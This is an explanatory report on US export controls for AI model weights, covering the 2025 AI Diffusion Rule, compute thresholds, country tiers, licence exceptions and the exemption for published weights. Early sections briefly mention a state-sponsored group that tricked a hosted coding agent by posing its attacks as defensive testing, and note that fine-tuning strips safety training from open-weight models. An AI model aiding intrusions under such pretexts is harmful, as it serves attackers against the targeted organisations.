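# Export controls on AI model weights, and whether law can keep frontier models closed

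## Withheld model weights and the law of export controls

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending the learned numbers of a trained AI model abroad or giving them to foreign nationals. The United States adopted its first such control in January 2025, covering the most advanced models whose developers had not published their weights, and repealed it in November 2026 without having enforced it. Between those dates, the government used the same body of law to restrict access to two models made by the American company Anthropic. Both episodes raise the question of whether law can keep the weights of the most capable models closed when a developer might otherwise release them. Where no law applies, the developer decides, and it can change its mind at any time until it publishes the weights, after which nobody can take them back.

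### What holding the weights allows

A current AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them through an enormous number of arithmetic operations until the model's outputs become useful, and the finished weights determine how the model responds to a user's input. They are expensive to produce, but they are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, though running it takes far more equipment than storing it.

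Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and, if it lets others use the model at all, provides hosted access, meaning use on servers that the developer or a partner controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the looser term "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or much of the code. The weights matter most for control because a person who has them can alter the model without that data or code.

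A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, change it quickly, and switch it off. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which, it concluded, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. In June 2026, it disabled two models for every user at short notice. Moonshot AI cannot monitor or disable copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines.

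Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. One method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples, which Özcan and colleagues say takes minimal cost and effort. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Tech Brew suggested in August 2026 that the ease of removing safeguards was one likely reason a White House plan to review models before release covered only closed ones, since reviewing safeguards achieves little if anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

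Hosted models can be misused too. The group that Anthropic caught had already tricked the hosted model by presenting the work as defensive security testing, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Hosting gives the provider a valuable chance to notice and respond to misuse, but doesn't prevent it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against reading that as proof of safety. A hospital or foreign ministry that runs its own copy of a model also cannot lose it because of a decision in Washington, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller states as a hedge.

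### Publishing, hosting and training

Arguments about "keeping a model closed" often conflate a developer's separate decisions about whether to publish the weights, whether to offer hosted access, and whether to train the model at all.

Most closed-weight models are closed only in the sense that the company has decided not to publish the weights. The weights stay on the company's servers while millions of people use the model through a website or a programming interface. In this report, "withholding" means only not publishing the weights.

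Refusing hosted access goes further, and companies often do it only partially. On 26 June 2026, for example, at the government's request, an AI developer other than Anthropic opened its newest models first to a small group of "trusted partners", with wider access to follow (Mayer Brown, on Mondaq, 2026). A company that refuses hosted access altogether still has the weights, which an employee could leak, an intruder could steal, or the company itself could later publish.

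Any trained model has weights that could leak, so the only way to rule out a leak is not to train it. American export law has little effect on that decision inside the United States, but it does affect training abroad, mainly by limiting the advanced chips that foreign developers can buy or rent.

A legal rule aimed at one of these decisions may leave the others untouched. A ban on sending weights abroad does not stop a foreign customer from using the model over the internet, and a ban on foreign use does not stop a competitor from training a similar model. Much of the confusion over what the United States did in 2025 and 2026 comes from treating controls on weights, access and chips as one policy.

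### How American export control works

Export control law governs what may leave a country and who may receive it. In the United States, the State Department covers weapons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy cover nuclear equipment and technology, and the Treasury administers embargoes. Most other goods, software and technical knowledge fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications.

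BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 (Federal Register, 2025). The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA also lets BIS officials work abroad to investigate suspected violations, check on buyers before granting a licence, and verify afterwards that the goods are where they should be.

Any export question begins with whether the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS applies the phrase to everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made goods. These include goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and goods made directly from specified American technology or in a plant that is itself the product of such technology. The rules covering the second group, called the foreign direct product rules, account for much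 of the EAR's effect on companies that have never shipped anything from the United States.

For AI, the most important exclusion from the regulations is published information and software, which BIS defines as material made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, and what a university teaches in its catalogue courses.

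An item subject to the EAR does not always need a licence. Whether it does depends first on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most destinations without a licence. BIS can also place a new item in a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, while it works out a permanent classification.

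BIS created ECCN 4E091 for model weights in January 2025. In these codes, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technology rather than software, whose letter is D. This classification affects who inside a company may handle the weights.

### An engineer sends a file

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company sends a file of model weights from San Francisco to the company's subsidiary in Dublin. The control list covers the file, and BIS requires a licence for every destination.

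Sending model weights out of the United States is an export, even if the sender and recipient work for the same company. ICPA (2009), an association for trade-compliance staff, noted that American companies could need several licences to run their day-to-day operations across borders.

If the Dublin office forwards the file to the company's Singapore office, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. American law applies even though both offices are outside the United States. If the Dublin office instead gives the file to a contractor across town, the file stays in Ireland but has a new user. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers that case, a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country.

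The engineer in San Francisco might need a licence even if she sends nothing abroad. If she gives a copy of the weights to a colleague at the next desk who is a Brazilian citizen without permanent residence in the United States, the EAR treat this as an export to Brazil. The rule on these "deemed exports" applies to technology and source code but not to object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. BIS classed weights as technology, which is what the letter E in their classification number means. Had it classed them as something like object code, an AI company could have let its foreign staff in California work with them without a licence. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a deemed-export requirement without exceptions would disrupt them badly.

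BIS does not treat sending unclassified technology or software as an export if the transfer is end-to-end encrypted to federal standards and meets a few further conditions. An encrypted file can therefore be sent across the Atlantic without a licence. But using a key or password to release its contents to a foreign person requires the same authorisation as an export would, so a licence may be needed before someone in Dublin opens the file.

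Suppose the colleague in Dublin never receives the file and only types questions to the model, which runs on a server in Oregon. For years, the accepted view was that this is not an export. The Mayer Brown lawyers point to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the regulations so long as no technology or source code was transferred. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance in which BIS reasoned that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit anything to the user. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took the opposite position on Anthropic's two models. Whether ECRA supports that position is in dispute, and an Anthropic customer has gone to court over it.

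### Licences and penalties

When a transaction needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The regulations often state in advance whether BIS is inclined to approve or deny the application. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless something about the case looks wrong. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to give BIS a reason to grant one. The January 2025 rule used both presumptions for advanced chips, as the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows. Applications to send chips to a short list of allied destinations had a presumption of approval. Applications for Macau and the 22 countries in "Country Group D:5", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, had a presumption of denial.

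A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence, provided the transaction meets stated conditions. These can concern the recipient, the destination, the purpose or the security of the place where the item will be kept. The engineer's company would look for an exception before applying for a licence. If it wrongly decided that the conditions were met and went ahead, it would have exported without a required licence.

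Under ECRA, a wilful violation of export controls is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, and in January 2025 it rose to $374,474. BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and bar it from exporting. For model weights, the cap based on transaction value could be far higher than the fixed one, although it is hard to value a copied file when the original stays in place.

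Misunderstanding the rules is a poor defence. LexBlog describes a penalty case over equipment that Exyte China transferred within China to the chipmaker SMIC. SMIC is on BIS's Entity List, so it may receive items subject to the EAR only with authorisation. The case involved 884 items, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, worth about $2.85 million in total. Local Chinese suppliers had handled the transactions. BIS accepted that Exyte China, which knew who the end user was, did not understand that it needed a licence, but pursued the case anyway.

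Developers' internal policies carry no penalties like these, which is why export law appeals to people who want weights to stay withheld. But the penalties apply to unauthorised exports, and the regulations don't cover published items. Under the January 2025 rule, an engineer who sent a controlled file to the wrong office could have been prosecuted, even though her employer could have legally posted the same file on a public website.

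### January 2025 to November 2026

BIS issued its control on weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and gave companies 120 days from publication to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department only planned to rescind it, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported a rescission. On 12 June 2026 the department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have its Mythos and Fable models. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a new rule, mainly about foreign companies' remote use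 of American chips, which also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It was due to take effect on publication three days later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

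## What the January 2025 rule controlled

The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the control list through a single entry, ECCN 4E091. It covered the "parameters" of any AI model whose training took 10^26 operations or more, a number written as 1 followed by 26 zeros. BIS defined parameters as any value that a model learns during training, which is another name for weights. Before sending such a file to anyone, a company had to work through these questions:

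1. Has the developer published the weights? If so, the entry does not apply.
2. Did training take at least 10^26 operations? If not, the entry does not apply either.
3. Does American export law reach the file, because it is in the United States or of American origin, or because someone made it abroad with controlled chips?
4. Who will receive the file, where, and in which country does the recipient's ultimate parent company have its headquarters?
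5. Does licence exception AIA, the only one open to weights, cover that recipient?
6. If not, is BIS likely to grant a licence?

In the rule published in the Federal Register, BIS explains its reasoning in a preamble. The amendments to the regulations follow, and only they are legally binding. The preamble and the amendments conflict on several points that mattered to companies.

### Why BIS wanted a control on weights

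BIS's first argument for the controls was the risk of misuse. It cited a February 2024 threat assessment in which the Director of National Intelligence said AI models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS wrote that experts from across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to such activities. This was a forecast about the next generation of models, and BIS supported it with the experts' agreement rather than test results.

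The rule singled out the weights because the rest of a model is easier to get. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse engineer much of what they don't publish. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so the code is of little use to someone who has neither the weights nor the chips.

BIS also worried that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist organisation the full abilities of an advanced model, and that anyone with the file could instantly send it anywhere in the world. BIS thought that every copy stored abroad added some risk of theft, even in an allied country with good export controls, so it required a licence for every destination.

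BIS also wanted American companies to keep selling AI abroad, and it accepted that they might have to store weights on foreign servers to serve foreign customers well. Its stated aim was for the weights of each new generation to spread in stages, so that the government and developers would have time to understand the risks and work on safeguards. It expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, and thought that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be useless. By BIS's own account, then, the control would delay the spread of a given level of capability but not stop it.

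### Counting to 10^26

BIS explained how to count operations in a technical note to the control-list entry. Take a very simple model with N parameters. When the model processes one piece of training data, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and training on D pieces costs

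C = 6 × N × D.

For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26.

That model is inside the control. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens is outside it:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

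The second developer would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Some models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters active for that token add to the operation count. A model with three trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, would use only 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens, so even a very large model could fall well outside the control.

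The formula is also only an estimate. BIS wanted developers to count the operations in every step of training, on any hardware, so a company close to the threshold needed its actual training records. Most companies would have known early whether their model would exceed the threshold, since developers of large models usually fix a compute budget before they start training.

### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

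The count of operations included fine-tuning and any other training done after the first, long phase, but not collecting and cleaning the data. A model whose first phase took 9.6 × 10^25 operations would have come under control once its developer used another 4 × 10^24 to improve it.

BIS also addressed a way around the threshold. A developer can train one model and have it write training data for a second, which passes on some of what the first model learned with much less computation. The second model's training might fall below the threshold if counted alone. Under the technical notes, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

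Suppose a company trains a closed-weight model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a second model, with 400 billion parameters, on another 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25. Both are below the threshold. But if the first model generated a fifth of the second one's data, and the company kept that data private, the first model's training counts towards the second model's total. So does generating those four trillion tokens, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 in all. The second model's total comes to about 1.1 × 10^26, so BIS would have controlled it but not the larger first model.

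If several closed-weight models supplied the data, the developer added only the training operations of the model that had used the most, and counted no operation twice. Under the note, a developer could avoid this addition by keeping the synthetic share below ten percent or by publishing the data.

Under a separate allowance, companies could build on a published model and keep the result outside the control if they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the binding figure is exactly a quarter of 10^26, which suggests that the mistake was in the preamble.

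This allowance would rarely have mattered in January 2025, when BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could have passed the threshold and kept the allowance only by starting from a published model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations. With a smaller model, the additional training needed to pass the threshold would have exceeded the allowance. For example, adding 7 × 10^25 operations to the 405-billion-parameter model above gives about 1.1 × 10^26, and the new weights would have needed a licence unless the company published them.

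### Where compute fails as a measure

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It cited general agreement among researchers that, for a fixed architecture, more compute goes with better performance. But developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the preamble that the makers of closed-weight models had private improvements that gave them more capability from the same compute. If such an improvement halves the compute needed for a given ability, a developer can match the 1.2 × 10^26-operation model above with 6 × 10^25 operations and export the result without a licence.

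The formula has a similar weakness. It multiplies parameters by data, so a model with half a trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens has the same count as a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. BIS noted that researchers disagreed about whether developers should maximise parameters or data, and nobody would expect every combination with the same count to produce an equally good model.

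BIS's own example of a dangerous system was a specialised model, trained on the functions of chemical compounds or on biological sequences, that could give a non-expert protocols and troubleshooting advice for a weapon. 4E091 would not have covered such a model if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though a lower count does not make it safer. The count also excluded computing used after training, so a developer could make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question without adding to the total.

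A wasteful training run could also pass 10^26 operations and produce a mediocre model. BIS partly corrected for this by exempting closed-weight models that were no more capable than the best model with published weights.

The threshold was a defensible way to choose which weight files deserved a closer look, because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins but learns how capable the model is only afterwards. BIS chose 10^26 operations partly because copies of models below that level were already in many countries and foreign developers offered similar ones. That reason would weaken as foreign developers caught up, and BIS promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

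### Three groups of countries

The rule treated a controlled file differently depending on who would receive it. BIS sorted the world's countries into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers.

The most favoured group, called "listed countries" below, had nineteen members: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

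Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5 were at the other end. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) shows that the group includes Cyprus, a European Union member, as well as China and Russia.

Most countries fell in between, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. Gibson Dunn interpreted this grouping to mean that the US government did not think these countries had yet adopted controls on advanced chips and computing power like its own.

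A company's group depended on its headquarters as well as its address. A Dublin office counted as Singaporean if it belonged to a Singaporean company or had a Singaporean ultimate parent, however many companies stood between them. BIS wrote the rule this way because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier rules did not cover, and a file of weights is much easier to pass along than a shipment of chips.

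### Licence exception AIA and secure storage

Licence exception AIA, short for Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let a company send controlled weights without applying to BIS if three conditions held. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed country, and the recipient itself could not be in Macau or a D:5 country. The weights also had to go into a facility that met certain security standards.

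The exception covers an engineer in San Francisco who sends a file to her company's Dublin subsidiary, provided that the subsidiary stores it securely. It also covers the subsidiary when it forwards the file to the company's own data centre in Singapore, because the parent company is American. It does not cover a transfer from that data centre to a Singaporean bank, regardless of the bank's security.

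In the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, the headquarters requirement applies to the entities that obtain the weights, not to the sender. Gibson Dunn's summary instead describes the exception as covering exports *by* companies from listed countries. On that reading, an American developer could have sent its weights to the Singaporean bank without a licence, as long as the bank stored them securely.

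It was also unclear whether the storage condition applied inside the listed countries. Gibson Dunn told clients that companies there would generally face no restrictions on access to weights. But in the binding text, the exception covers weights only "subject to the additional requirements" of the paragraph that contains the storage condition. On a literal reading, the Dublin office needed a secure facility, like the Singapore data centre.

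The security standards came from guidelines that BIS wrote for data centres seeking advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. Three of the paragraphs applied to weights:

- **The building and its systems.** The facility had to meet security requirements based on FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also wanted server rooms without windows, and either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.
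- **The weights themselves.** They had to be on devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface there, such as one for putting questions to the model.
- **The staff.** Operators had to vet people before letting them into the data centre unescorted. They had to rule out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based there. They also needed a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

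The six-month test was strict. Transferring a one-terabyte file out of a building in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slow even for a home internet connection. Nearly any ordinary network link to the weights would therefore have needed the narrow interface.

Companies had a year from publication to meet these standards, according to BIS. Anyone buying chips under the same exception had to sign a certification first, but BIS did not require one from recipients of weights. The conditions applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its only copy on servers in California did not have to meet them, even though that copy would be just as useful if stolen.

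### How BIS would have judged an application

A company that could not use the exception had to apply for a licence. Under the binding text, BIS would presume denial if the end user, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters outside the listed countries.

The rule was therefore much stricter with the middle group on weights than on chips. BIS would presume approval of chip exports to a middle-group company until its country had used up a quota, but would presume denial of any export of weights to the same company. At least on paper, exports of weights to Singapore faced the same presumption of denial as exports to China.

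| Recipient's headquarters | Recipient's location | Exception AIA | Presumption in the binding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed country | Listed or middle-group country | Yes, with secure storage | None stated |
| Listed country | Macau or D:5 | No | None stated |
| Middle-group country | Anywhere | No | Denial |
| Macau or D:5 | Anywhere | No | Denial |

The preamble confuses matters by describing the licensing policy in two conflicting ways. In one passage, BIS stated a presumption of denial for every application involving controlled weights. In another, it stated a presumption of approval for listed countries and denial for all others, based on destination and with no mention of headquarters. A Brazilian company's London office would therefore have faced a presumption of denial under the binding text but a presumption of approval under the second passage. An American company's Shanghai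 office would have faced a presumption of denial under the preamble but no presumption under the binding text. It would still have needed a licence, which BIS would very likely have been reluctant to grant.

The control on weights also depended on the chip quotas. Refusing to send a model to a country achieves little if companies there can buy enough chips to train their own. BIS set the quotas so that companies in the middle group could train models short of the frontier. It allowed approved data centres more chips, but kept their clusters about twelve months behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need.

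### Foreign employees

BIS removed most of the deemed-export problem by exempting the "permanent regular employees" of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a listed country. The engineer's Brazilian colleague could open the file without a licence if he was such an employee.

This exemption did not depend on the employee's nationality, so it would have covered a Chinese citizen in the same job. In the preamble, BIS referred more loosely to "persons employed" by these companies. Neither wording covered a visiting researcher who was not on the staff. The foreign staff of a Brazilian company's California office were also excluded because their employer was Brazilian, and BIS would have reviewed any application to let them see controlled weights under a presumption of denial.

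### Cloud firms that train models for foreign customers

Suppose the Brazilian company's California office rents computing power from an American cloud firm and trains a model there with 10^26 operations. The cloud firm then hands over the weights. This transfer takes place within the United States, so it is not in itself an export, but the office could then send the weights to São Paulo in minutes.

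BIS responded by adding a "red flag", or warning sign, to its guidance on how exporters should check their customers. It applied when a cloud firm was helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The firm should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the firm should either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that if the customer exported the weights without a licence, the cloud firm would have aided and abetted the violation.

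The red flag made it harder for the cloud firm to claim later that it had never considered the risk that the customer would export the weights. It was weaker than a legal presumption that the customer would do so, and it did not stop the firm from training the model. A customer could still say that the file would stay in California.

BIS was stricter about data centres abroad because it could attach conditions to the chips. A company that bought chips under exception AIA had to certify that it would not rent them to customers from outside the listed countries to train a 4E091 model without permission. Operators of data centres with BIS's advance approval accepted a similar ban, and also could not train such a model for themselves outside the listed countries.

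### Hosted access

The rule did not cover hosted access. BIS wrote that it was adding no new restrictions on using models through applications and programming interfaces, and it presented this as an advantage of controlling where the weights are. People worldwide could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in places BIS trusted. The rule did not exclude users in China, although developers could still refuse them and other laws could still apply.

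In its guidelines for approved data centres, BIS said it would prohibit hosted use there only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

A company that wants its model to respond quickly in Singapore may have to run it on servers there, which means exporting the weights. Exception AIA let an American developer export them to its own data centre there or to one owned by, say, a French cloud company, but not to a Singaporean cloud company on the same terms.

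### Models trained outside the United States

BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States, through a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l) of the regulations. The rule treated a data centre much like a factory, with chips and servers as its "major components" and weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and on a list of controlled types, closed-weight models that passed the threshold were also subject to the EAR, whatever their destination.

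An earlier foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The EAR could therefore cover a model trained in France on chips made in Taiwan, if those chips were designed with American software. The model remained covered after a developer fine-tuned it or compressed it by storing its numbers less precisely, even if the developer used other hardware for that step.

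A French developer could have used exception AIA to send such weights to a German company with a secure facility. To send them to a Swiss company, it would have needed a US licence, with a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer that trained a closed-weight model on such chips in Shanghai would have needed a licence on the same terms to pass the weights to a customer in Beijing, because the requirement also covered transfers within a country.

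Some of the earliest objections came from lawyers advising the companies affected. Two weeks after BIS issued the rule, Gibson Dunn called the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and expected few closed-weight models anywhere to fall outside it, since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce the provision abroad. BIS had arguably been writing such rules faster than it could enforce them, and the firm thought it unclear how foreign developers would learn of the new one, or whether they would accept American licensing if they did.

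This objection is serious because customs officers can sometimes stop a crate of chips, but American officials have nothing to inspect when one Chinese company transfers weights to another. BIS could have pressured a foreign developer through its chip supply, which may have been the more realistic threat, but that would have done little about a model that already existed.

The whole rule, covering chips as well as weights, drew 67 public comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule before companies had to follow it, so it remained unknown whether foreign developers would have complied.

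## The exemption for published weights and the limits on banning publication

A developer could avoid all of these requirements by posting its weights on the internet for anyone to download. BIS excluded published weights from the control in Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, however much computing their training had taken. Note 2 also excluded some closed-weight models once a published model matched them.

### What counts as published

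For Note 1, BIS used the definition of "published" in section 734.7 of the EAR, which already applied to other technology and software. Material posted on an open website counts as published. The publisher may charge for it, as long as anyone who pays can have it.

The definition concerns access and redistribution rather than use. A model whose licence forbids military use, as Meta's did, would probably still count as published if users could share copies. But a developer has not published its model if it vets applicants and turns some away, or if it sends copies to five hundred customers under confidentiality agreements.

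### Why BIS left published weights alone

BIS based the exemption on its view in January 2025 that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. BIS also listed benefits of open weights. Small research groups used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the models for themselves. Small companies used them to build products, such as translation software, that needed expertise the big developers lacked.

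In the preamble published in the Federal Register, BIS contrasted this with closed-weight models, which it thought could be used only by the developer, parties that negotiated with the developer or a deployer, and anyone who stole the weights. This understates access through hosted services, which people can use without negotiating. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS presented hosted access as an advantage of the rule.

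BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep watching. It took this position largely from another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had studied the question in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* explains that the agency considered three options and chose to monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, rather than restrict the weights or accept or promote openness.

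NTIA's main reason for not recommending restrictions was a lack of evidence. Policy should turn on the marginal risk of publication, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed-weight models, search engines and textbooks. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". It wanted the government to plan its possible responses to different risk scenarios in advance. NTIA left restrictions available for later and did not conclude that open weights are safe at every level of capability.

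### How a new release freed closed models

Note 2 rested on the argument that people who want to misuse AI have little reason to steal a model if anyone can download a stronger one. BIS therefore saw no point in burdening the weaker model's developer.

The note exempted any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations than the number a developer would need to match the best published model, here called M. The control therefore started at 10^26 operations or M, whichever was higher. For example, if M was 4 × 10^25, the control started at 10^26. If somebody then published a much better model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26.

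| Training operations of the closed-weight model | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| 3 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| 8 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

After the release, the first two companies could send their weights to a customer in Beijing without a licence under 4E091. The allowance for building on published models, which can be as large as a quarter of M, would also rise to 10^26 operations. A company could train the new model with up to that many further operations, and the result would be uncontrolled even if the company kept it private.

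The definition of "published" has no nationality condition, so the publisher could be anyone. A Chinese company's release could loosen the American control on American closed-weight models without BIS doing anything. The level would be unlikely to fall again, because the published copies would remain in circulation. Gibson Dunn also expected BIS to raise the 10^26 figure by amendment.

In the preamble, however, BIS described the exemption in terms of how powerful a model was, while Note 2 based it on the number of training operations. If a very efficient developer published a model that beat every closed-weight one after only 8 × 10^25 operations, all the closed-weight models would be exempt on the preamble's account. On a literal reading of the note, M could not be more than 8 × 10^25, because the developer would have shown that this many operations is enough to train such a model. The control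 would still start at 10^26, and a company with a worse model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations would still need a licence.

BIS could have avoided this result by reading M as the number a typical developer would need, but it would then have had to decide whose methods were typical. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* read M as the number of operations needed to train the published model, and described the threshold as floating upwards. On that reading, the threshold would have risen much more slowly if open-weight developers found ways to train with less computing.

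Capability was also hard to measure. Note 2 referred to an "aggregate" of widely used benchmarks, while the new procedure for classification requests, reproduced by AGORA, referred to an "average". Neither named the benchmarks. Two models with the same average can perform very differently on questions about viruses or software flaws, so a closed-weight model could be weaker overall than a published one and still be more useful to someone planning an attack.

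A company could classify its own model using BIS's online guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find the comparison very difficult.

### Whether any clause reached publication

The licence requirement, the foreign direct product rule and licence exception AIA all applied to weights "specified in" 4E091. Note 1 removed published weights from that entry, so none of the three covered them.

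The guidelines for approved data centres did not ban intentional publication either. They end with an unnumbered clause, headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in "this document" applies to or prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Putting controlled weights on a public server might otherwise look like a breach of paragraph 8, which limited where an operator could store or transfer them.

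"This document" most naturally means the guidelines, which the paragraph before the clause calls "this agreement". On that reading, the clause covers the security paragraphs that exception AIA borrowed from the guidelines, but not the whole rule. A company therefore could not breach those security standards merely by publishing.

The word "intentional" means that a company that loses its weights through poor security gets no protection. It is less clear whether stolen weights count as "published" if a thief posts them on an open website. The public can then obtain them, and the definition does not obviously require that the person who posted them had any right to do so. The thief's first transfer abroad could still have been an unlicensed export.

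Weights are unpublished until release, which also created a problem for early copies. Developers often send these to hosting companies so that the companies can offer the model on launch day, and a developer would have needed a licence to send one to a company headquartered in Singapore. The definition protects authors who send material to editors or reviewers with a view to publication, but a cloud company is not clearly either. A developer could avoid the problem by uploading the file straight to a public page.

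The rule restricted the private transfer of weights that developers were already keeping closed. It could have complicated preparations for a release, but it did not forbid one.

### The same model, posted and sent privately

An American company that trains a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, and publishes the weights needs no licence under the rule. It doesn't have to notify BIS, test the model or wait before publishing. A military laboratory in Beijing can download the weights the same day. If matching the published model would take 10^27 operations, every closed-weight model trained with fewer is also exempt, and anyone may privately train the published model with up to 2.5 × 10^26 more operations.

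If the company keeps the model closed and sends a single copy to a bank in São Paulo, it needs a licence. BIS will presume denial, even if the bank has strong physical security. Exporting the weights without a licence could bring criminal and civil penalties under ECRA. If the customer is instead in Munich and has a German parent, the company can use exception AIA, provided that the customer stores the weights securely.

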